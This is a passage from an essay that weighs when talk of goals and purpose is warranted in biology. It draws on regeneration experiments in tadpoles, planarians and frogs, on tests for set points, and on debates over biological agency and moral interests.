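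Powers's test also requires showing that the system senses the variable it controls, and nobody yet knows how a tadpole detects that its face is abnormal. Perhaps each piece of cartilage responds only to pressure from its neighbours, and these local adjustments balance when the face is normal. If so, the tadpole corrects towards a target shape although nothing in it represents a face, just as no part of *E. coli* stores the set point of its kinase.

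### Heads that tolerate barium

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow any part of the body, including the head. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, put them in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes. The worms' heads disintegrated, but then they grew new heads that tolerated the barium. The activity of relatively few genes had changed. Levin and Resnik regard this as problem-solving, because they think the worms had to find those few genes in the whole genome to deal with a danger that was new to them.

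In the 2019 experiment, the researchers pooled the worms before measuring gene activity, so they couldn't tell whether each worm had found its own solution. They also didn't separate the effects of barium from those of growing a new head. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) addressed both problems in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*. They sequenced worms one at a time and compared 12 that had regrown their heads in barium with six intact worms and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water.

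Compared with the intact worms, those in barium had 132 genes with clearly different activity, and those regrown from tails had 1,853. Most of the 132 were not among the 1,853, so the response to barium isn't just ordinary regeneration. Ten of the 12 worms in barium had settled into much the same pattern, and the other two may have settled into a different one. Whether worms were kept alone or in groups of 30 made almost no difference.

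An inherited response to this kind of stress would produce the same pattern in every worm. If each worm instead searched at random among many workable patterns, the results should vary, as they did between repetitions of the yeast experiment. Kapsetaki and colleagues found something closer to an inherited response, and they acknowledge that the ability to regenerate in barium may be "intrinsically encoded". Genes linked to heavy-metal stress were also more active in the larger group than in the other two worms, so the problem may not have been completely new to the worms' cells.

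The results don't rule out a search. The worms were clones, and if only one or two patterns of gene activity work, every successful search would end in the same place. Kapsetaki and colleagues also sampled only worms with fully regrown heads, and some of the others had died. To tell a search from an inherited response, they would need to see whether a worm tries patterns that fail before it reaches one that works. They can't yet do this, because measuring a worm's gene activity kills it.

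### Eyes and legs from a small trigger

In other experiments, a simple intervention led to the growth of a complex organ. In 2012 Vaibhav Pai and colleagues changed the membrane voltage, the electrical difference between the inside and outside of a cell, in parts of frog embryos. Some of the embryos grew well-formed eyes far from where eyes normally develop, although the researchers had not supplied instructions for making a lens or a retina.

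But a fixed routine for building an eye that starts when the voltage reaches a certain level would give the same result. In 1995 Walter Gehring and colleagues switched on a single gene in the wings and legs of fruit flies and produced extra eyes there, which most biologists took as evidence of a genetic routine. Pai's experiment shows that voltage can help start the routine. To show that the cells steer towards an eye, we would have to disturb an eye as it forms and see whether it still turns out normal.

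The leg experiment has the same weakness. *Ectopic blastema induction by nerve deviation and skin wounding* explains that an adult *Xenopus* that loses a leg grows only a spike, a cone of cartilage without joints, branches or muscle. In 2022 Nirosha Murugan and colleagues reported that a single day's treatment could change this. *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states*, a later study of tissue from nine treated and nine untreated frogs, describes the procedure. The researchers amputated the right hind leg through the middle of the thigh bone. An hour later they fitted the stump of each treated frog with a silk-based device containing five drugs, and removed it after 24 hours. The original experiment also had a group that wore the device without the drugs.

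Over the next 18 months, the treated frogs grew limbs with bone, nerves and blood vessels. These limbs were much more complex than those of either comparison group, and the frogs used them better. The drugs were gone after a day, so they can't have directed each stage of the growth. But every frog has already built its legs once, and the drugs may have restarted that routine or removed something blocking it. The second possibility fits *Secreted inhibitors drive the loss of regeneration competence in Xenopus limbs* (Aztekin, Hiscock and colleagues, 2021), which found that inhibitors secreted in the limb make it lose its ability to regenerate.

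The untreated frogs are a problem for the idea of a target shape. If the stump's set point is a whole leg, a spike is a large error, yet growth stops and the error remains for the rest of the frog's life. The experiment doesn't show whether an adult stump lacks this set point or has it but can't correct the error.

### Changing the target without changing the genes

Trees did badly on Flint's test of retargetability, but a small change can give a planarian a different target. If researchers cut a planarian and briefly use a drug to block the channels that connect its cells, it can grow a head at each end. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that these worms continue to produce two heads when cut again in plain water, long after the drug has left their tissues.

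The worms don't go back to having one head once the drug has gone, so something other than the DNA sequence must carry the difference. Levin and Resnik describe it as a memory, stored as an electrical pattern, of what the worm should build if it is injured.

Alternatively, the cells may form a network with two stable states, and the drug may move it from one to the other. Like a light switch, the network would then stay in its new state without storing any memory of a shape. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes a related experiment in which the same kind of treatment gave worms of one species heads shaped like those of three other species. A computer model of the cells and the physical forces between them reproduced these shapes.

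Better evidence for a memory came in 2017, when Fallon Durant and colleagues found that some treated worms grew only one head and looked normal, but when the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, many of the pieces grew two. The body these worms would regrow no longer matched the one they had, which is one sign of a representation. But pieces of the same kind of worm could grow either one head or two, in about the same proportions as after the original treatment. This looks more like a switch that can fall either way than a stored plan of a two-headed worm.

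### Discovery and cheap control

Levin and Resnik defend goal-based models on practical grounds, mainly that these models lead to discoveries. They don't claim that biologists will ever find a tissue whose behaviour breaks the laws of chemistry. The experimental results are consistent with what biologists know about genes and proteins, but nobody predicted them from that knowledge. Levin and his colleagues found them by treating tissues as systems that store information and pursue goals. These experiments are a good answer to DiFrisco and Gawne, who have dismissed biological agency as a concept without a research programme.

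Even if the idea that tissues have goals leads researchers to useful experiments, that is a weak argument that tissues really have them, because a false idea can also lead to a useful experiment. Ideas about goals can also mislead. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, give the example of worker bees. Biologists once thought that workers existed to serve the queen, and this belief hid how much the workers collectively control her.

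Levin and Resnik's other argument concerns how much effort control takes. An engineer who tried to build a leg cell by cell would need a vast number of instructions, whereas the frogs needed one day of drugs. They propose using the ratio of the information and effort we put in to the result we get out to judge whether we are dealing with a system at the right level. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but getting a large result from little effort shows only that most of the organisation is already in the system, not that the system corrects its errors. Pressing a button on a music player also produces an hour of music for very little effort, and the player would carry on in the same way if someone unplugged the speakers.

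Some of their replies to critics are more convincing than others.

- Biologists already explain many things without mentioning agency. Levin and Resnik agree, and say that natural selection or simple causal roles may be all we need for many adaptations and for homeostasis.
- Developing tissues only follow the rules of chemistry. So do brains, they reply, so this can't show that tissues lack goals. This is right, but it doesn't show that tissues have them either.
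- Complexity is easy to mistake for intelligence. They accept this, and insist that observation alone is never enough and that researchers must interfere with a system to find out what it can do. By this standard, the tadpole faces are much better evidence than the eyes or the legs.
- It would be strange to find cognition without a brain. They answer that ion channels and electrical connections between cells are far older than brains. But heart muscle uses both to keep its beat in time, and this gives us no reason to think that a heart makes decisions.

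### Bourrat and Barron's relocation test

Even if something in a tadpole corrects towards a normal face, the goal could belong to the cells, the tissues or the whole animal. Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment for deciding which levels are candidates for having goals. Suppose we remove an entity from its place and put it somewhere random in its normal environment. If it can still maintain itself and reproduce for a time, it is a candidate. If it survives only when put back in a particular position in something larger, any goal probably belongs to the larger thing.

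| Entity | Candidate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | No | A cell copies it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA |
| Chromosome | Only within the nucleus | It has its own starting points for copying, but needs the machinery there |
| Retrotransposon that makes its own copying proteins | Yes, within a cell | It can insert new copies of itself elsewhere in the genome |
| Retrotransposon that doesn't | Only if others supply the proteins | Without them it is like any other gene |
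| Cell | Usually | Many survive a move and some divide, but long motor neurons die |
| Tissue | Usually not | A skin graft dies without a blood supply, though very small grafts can manage |
| Organ | Usually not | Surgeons have to reconnect it to vessels and nerves |
| Organism | Yes | It can live elsewhere in its habitat |
| Insect colony | Often | Beekeepers routinely move whole hives |

Organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells, seem to be a counterexample, since they live outside any body. Bourrat and Barron answer that an organoid left at a random spot in a laboratory would die, because it needs very particular conditions. They admit that the test's results depend on the choice of environment, which is partly arbitrary. They treat whether it is useful to talk about goals as a separate question.

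The test is a reasonable guide to which things sustain themselves, but it isn't a fair test of Levin's claim. Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, while Levin's claim is about shape. A homing torpedo would fail the test because it can't repair or copy itself, but it still corrects its course towards a ship. A rat's brain would also fail, because it dies when removed from the rat, yet whatever represents food as the rat's goal is presumably in its brain. So something can need support from a larger system and still contain the part that sets the goal.

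The test is more useful against a careless version of Levin's claim. In his best experiments, a whole tadpole or a piece of planarian large enough to become a new worm recovers its shape, and both can live on their own. (A tadpole can't reproduce yet, but it will if it survives.) The results give us no reason to attribute the goal to the cartilage rather than to the tadpole. Bourrat and Barron rightly warn against crediting a part with a goal that only the whole has.

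Transplants can provide more direct evidence about where a target is. In 1931 Victor Twitty and Joseph Schwind exchanged the limb buds of a large and a small species of salamander. On well-fed hosts, each limb grew to about the normal size for its donor species, not its host. The limb depended on its host for blood, so it would fail the relocation test, but its size depended mostly on the limb itself. The limb might have had a set point, or only a growth rate that slows with age in a fixed way. Removing part of the transplanted limb as it grew would help to decide between these, because a limb with a set point should make up the loss and then stop at its usual size.

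## When is the language of purpose warranted in biology?

A biologist who says that a transplanted salamander limb grows in order to reach its usual size could mean literally that the limb has a set point and corrects towards it. She could instead be using shorthand, either for whatever mechanism stops the growth or for past selection for limbs of about that size. Or she could be making a guess that suggests an experiment, such as cutting back the limb.

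These uses need different support. The literal claim is warranted only if the limb responds to interference as a system with that goal would. The shorthand is warranted only if somebody knows the longer account, at least in outline. The guess needs no evidence beforehand, but it has to lead to a prediction that could fail. Problems arise when a biologist starts with a guess or a shorthand and ends with a literal claim, without finding new evidence.

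### Goals and steps

Bourrat and Barron sort biological explanations by whether the system is a candidate for having goals and by whether the explanation mentions a goal or describes what happens step by step. They use their relocation test to decide whether a system is a candidate.

| | Explained by steps | Explained by a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a candidate for goals** | The reactions in a biochemical pathway | A gene "aims" to make copies of itself |
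| **A candidate for goals** | How a plant's cells respond to drought | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |

A full step-by-step explanation of the heart would fill a book, covering how blood flows through elastic vessels, how muscle contracts and how nerves work. Often it is enough to know that the heart is for pumping blood, even though the heart isn't the kind of thing that has goals.

The table is a good guide to which explanations are useful, but we can't use it to tell whether a literal claim is true. Bourrat and Barron deliberately leave open whether any of their candidates really has a goal. Something can also fail their test and still have a set point, as with the salamander limb.

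### How readily people see purpose

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a box with a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living things, mostly people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

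Trained scientists also see purposes that aren't there. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked 80 physical scientists to judge whether one-sentence explanations were true or false. Some of the sentences gave nature a purpose it doesn't have, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had about three seconds for each sentence accepted 29 per cent of these false explanations, while those with unlimited time accepted 15 per cent. Students and members of the public accepted about half overall. In a second study, humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, so a long education seems to help but a scientific one has no special advantage.

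DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, think this bias may explain why so many people believe that all organisms are agents. They rightly acknowledge that it doesn't show the belief is unjustified, since people who see purpose too readily will still see it where it exists. But the bias does affect how much weight an intuition deserves. Suppose scientists accept 95 per cent of true statements about purpose, with or without time pressure. When an unhurried scientist accepts a statement, the odds that it is true rise about sixfold (0.95/0.15), compared with about threefold for a hurried one. An intuition of purpose is therefore some evidence, but much weaker than an experiment like Dickinson's, whose result doesn't depend on how the rat looks to an observer.

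In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball reads the 1944 film differently. Heider and Simmel planned the movements to suggest a story, so he thinks viewers were right to detect goals and wrong only about whose they were. This is a fair point, and it means the film can't show how often people go wrong about nature. But Ball also suggests that nobody has ever observed such movements without goal-directedness somewhere behind them. In 2020 Caleb Meredith and colleagues reported that a droplet of one oil can chase a droplet of another through soapy water, because oil passes between them more easily in one direction than the other. Pursuit alone therefore isn't a reliable sign of a goal, but the droplets' movements are much simpler than those in the film, so Ball may be right about long and varied sequences.

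### Naming the wrong beneficiary

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals restrain their own breeding so that their group doesn't run out of food. If so, a bird that lays few eggs is acting for the good of the group. Critics replied that birds without this restraint would leave more offspring and take over. A simpler explanation is that a pair that lays few eggs may be raising as many young as it can. In 1964 Christopher Perrins found support for this when he added chicks to swifts' nests to make broods of four. Fewer young survived from these nests than from broods of three.

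The old belief that worker bees exist to serve their queen was a similar mistake. Workers build the cells in which new queens develop and feed the larvae inside, so they strongly influence when the colony replaces its queen. Biologists could reasonably ask what the workers' behaviour is for, but they mistakenly assumed that they already knew who benefited.

Asking what worker ants should "prefer" led to a discovery about the sex ratios of their colonies. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker shares on average three quarters of her genes with a full sister but only a quarter with a brother. A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. In 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare reasoned that workers should therefore "prefer" to raise more females than the queen would. This preference should be weaker if the queen has mated with several males, because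 many of the workers' sisters are then only half-sisters. In 1994 Liselotte Sundström tested this in the ant *Formica truncorum* and found that colonies raised mostly females if the queen had mated once and mostly males if she had mated several times.

### What would a gene want?

Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, defend this kind of reasoning even for genes, as long as someone then checks it with a mathematical model. Their best example is genomic imprinting. An animal normally uses both copies of a gene, one from each parent, but for a few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants, a copy's activity depends on which parent it came from.

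David Haig explained this by asking what each copy of a gene would do if it were trying to spread. Suppose a fetus can draw extra food from its mother, which raises its own reproductive success by 1 unit but lowers that of her later young by 4 units in total. A copy that came from the mother has a half chance of being in each of those young, so its expected loss is 2, which exceeds its gain of 1. A copy that came from the father can be in them only if they have the same father. If one in five does, the chance is one in ten and the expected loss is only 0.4. Selection therefore favours a gene that makes the fetus draw more food when it comes from the father than when it comes from the mother.

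In mice, *Igf2*, a gene for a growth-promoting protein, is active mainly on the copy inherited from the father, while *Igf2r*, a gene whose product removes that protein, is active mainly on the copy from the mother. Ågren and Patten report that the evidence on imprinting in general largely fits Haig's theory. Conventional genetic models later confirmed that imprinting could evolve in this way, but only under narrow assumptions, such as every female mating with exactly two males.

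The same approach worked less well for the X chromosome. Females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so an X spends two thirds of its time in females. If the X were an agent, it should "want" to help females even if that did males some harm. But in Manus Patten's 2019 model, a new gene on the X could spread more easily if it helped males.

A simplified calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose a gene helps one sex and harms the other, and a female with one copy gets three quarters of the full benefit or suffers one quarter of the full harm. Almost every female carrying a new gene has only one copy, so the gene spreads if two thirds of its effect in these females plus one third of its effect in males is positive.

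| Effect of a male's single copy | Benefit needed if the gene helps males | Benefit needed if it helps females |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as two copies in a female | More than 1/2 of the harm | More than 2/3 of the harm |
| As strong as one copy in a female | More than 2/3 of the harm | More than 1/6 of the harm |

A gene spreads more easily by helping males under the first assumption, which Patten's model made, but much more easily by helping females under the second. Asking what the chromosome would want correctly identifies which sex matters more to its transmission, but leaves out how strongly a gene acts in each sex, and that can reverse the result.

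Ågren and Patten also give a case where the reasoning seems to predict too much. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, usually pass to offspring through only one parent, which leads to conflicts with the genes in the nucleus. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, also usually come from one parent, yet similar conflicts involving them seem to be very rare. So asking what a gene would want is a productive way to generate hypotheses, but a plausible answer isn't evidence that a hypothesis is true.

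### The dispute over biological agency

Some biologists and philosophers make the much stronger claim that real agency is a basic feature of all living things. Denis Walsh defended this view in his 2015 book, *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*. According to Buskell and Currie (2017) in *Forces, friction and fractionation*, the central idea is that biology is fundamentally about organisms, and that organisms are fundamentally teleological.

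Walsh then worked with the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek to apply the idea to research. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2022) define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own development, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. They say this requires neither intention nor consciousness. They think studying agency would help explain three things that gene-focused biology explains poorly: why individuals differ, what they inherit, and how new traits arise.

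Sultan's own work on plants shows the kind of evidence they have in mind. In 2012 she, Jacob Herman and colleagues reported that smartweed seedlings did better in dry soil if their parents and grandparents had also grown in dry soil. A plant's response to drought can therefore help its descendants.

DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists can already explain such results. Mechanisms explain how an organism responds to its surroundings, and natural selection explains why the response usually helps. If a stem cell develops differently in different tissues, for example, biologists can include the signals from each tissue in the mechanism without mentioning agency. They also argue that persistence and plasticity are too easy to find. Animals tend towards death from almost any starting point, and towards the ground whenever they leave it, but neither is a goal. Saying that a wound heals because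 the organism is an agent doesn't help either, because it doesn't explain why some wounds don't heal.

The wound example is their best argument. An explanation in terms of agency has to predict something, but "the organism is an agent" is true of every organism whether or not it heals, so it doesn't predict healing.

However, they go too far in saying that attributing goals is arbitrary unless a system can report what it has in mind. A rat can't report that it wants food, but experimenters can test this by making the food unpleasant and checking whether the rat still works for it. Powers's test can identify a set point without a report or any knowledge of how the system evolved. Both methods establish particular goals, which is more useful than a general claim that the system has agency.

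Defenders of agency have replied in two main ways. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, Sultan says that the critics misunderstood the proposal, and that agency is a physical outcome of natural processes, not something "spooky". Ball says that DiFrisco and Gawne treat agency as a rival explanation when it is something to be explained. Photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, but nobody rejects the idea of photosynthesis for that reason. Selection may explain why hares run from foxes, but not why a particular hare turned left at a given moment.

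Ball's reply answers the charge of mysticism, but if agency is only something to be explained, it can't also provide the explanations that Sultan, Moczek and Walsh want from it. Ball also exaggerates in claiming that adaptation by itself "predicts nothing", since an optimality model came close to predicting the mating time of dung flies. Okasha, whom Quanta Magazine also quotes, thinks that "agency" is often just a grander name for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. This seems true of the smartweed, because the results would be just as interesting if nobody had called the plants agents.

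Sultan, Ball and their critics all accept that organisms work by physical mechanisms that evolution produced. They disagree about whether a general theory of agency would add anything. The essay in Quanta Magazine is hopeful about such a theory but says that nobody has one yet. Until one exists, biologists have good reason to study particular goals but little reason to explain anything by agency in general.

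### Restating a claim without purpose

One way to check a statement about purpose is to restate it without the purpose and see what is missing. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins allowed himself to write about genes as if they had aims only because he could restate those phrases without the aims.

| Statement | Restated without purpose | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A gene is trying to spread | Genes whose effects increase their numbers become more common | Nothing except vividness |
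| The heart is for pumping blood | Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood | Nothing except brevity |
| The ozone layer exists to protect life | The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light | A false account of why it exists |
| *E. coli* swims to find food | *E. coli* tumbles less often when certain chemicals become more concentrated | A likely reason why the behaviour evolved |
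| The rat presses the lever to get food | The rat presses the lever when it sees it | The prediction that it will press less if the food turns bad |

We lose a prediction about what the system itself will do only in the last case. We could restore that prediction by adding conditions to the rule, but the conditions would restate the purpose in other words, as with the animal that follows the smell of food.

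A complete description of the rat's nervous system would also restore the prediction without mentioning a goal. But we would lose generality, as Fulda's example of the cheetah suggests. Two cheetahs may differ in many details of nerve and muscle, yet both turn left because the gazelle did. We could predict both turns from separate descriptions of their nerves, but we could not easily see from those descriptions what the two animals had in common.

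It is reasonable to use the language of purpose as shorthand when it can be translated into terms that do not mention purpose, and as a literal claim when every attempted translation either fails to make a correct prediction that the original made or still refers to the goal under another name.

### From goals to minds

Even a literal claim that something has a goal doesn't imply that it has a mind, let alone that it is conscious. Levin and Resnik list 26 characteristics associated with intelligence, from persistence to morality. They think consciousness appears somewhere along this range but have no clear view of how or why. Their vocabulary still makes it easy to confuse having a goal with having a mind. For example, they write of "persuading" cells, meaning changing the information the cells store.

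An experiment from 1853 shows how far goal-directed behaviour can go without a brain. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the side of a decapitated frog. The frog wiped it off with the nearer foot, and when Pflüger cut off that foot, it eventually used the other one. He concluded that the spinal cord must be conscious. Thomas Huxley later pointed out that people with a severed spinal cord may pull a leg away when someone tickles the foot, yet say that they feel nothing. Their response shows that a well-aimed movement is weak evidence of feeling. It doesn't prove that the frog's spinal cord felt nothing, because a spinal cord can't report anything.

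The inference fails in the other direction too. A rat that presses a lever from habit isn't acting on a desire for food, but we have no reason to think it feels less pain than a rat that is acting on such a desire.

### From goals to interests

The philosopher Paul Taylor (not the Taylor who argued with Wiener) thought that an organism's goals matter morally even if it feels nothing. In *Respect for Nature* (1986) he called every organism a "teleological center of life", meaning that it pursues its own good in its own way. Water can be in a tree's interest even though the tree isn't interested in anything. Taylor used further arguments to conclude that people owe all organisms respect.

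Thermostats and homing torpedoes also pursue goals, so he needed a reason to leave machines out. He argued that a machine's purposes come from the people who made it. Oil is good for an engine only because a working engine is good for its users.

In 2013 John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that this answer doesn't work. If a plant feels nothing, something else must make certain outcomes good for it, and they thought the best candidate was its history of selection. But people select artefacts too, by keeping the designs that do a job well. An organism built in a laboratory to make fuel gets its purposes from its makers, as an engine does, yet it would be odd to say that this organism has no good of its own if a wild microbe that works in the same way has one. Basl and Sandler accepted that ordinary artefacts therefore have a good of their own too. Basl later used the comparison with artefacts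 to argue that organisms without feeling don't matter morally in their own right.

On the organisational account, a plant's standard of success is its own, which might distinguish plants from engines. But the account doesn't explain why anyone else should care whether the plant meets that standard.

Evolved purposes are a poor guide to what is good for an animal. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials that DiFrisco and Gawne discuss, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding, and die soon afterwards. Males lived longer when researchers kept them away from females. The frenzy evolved because it led to more offspring, and a male in the middle of it may be pursuing a goal as vigorously as any animal can. If his interests were whatever his behaviour evolved to achieve, his life would count as a success. Most people would say the frenzy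 is bad for him, because they are thinking about what he feels and how long he lives.
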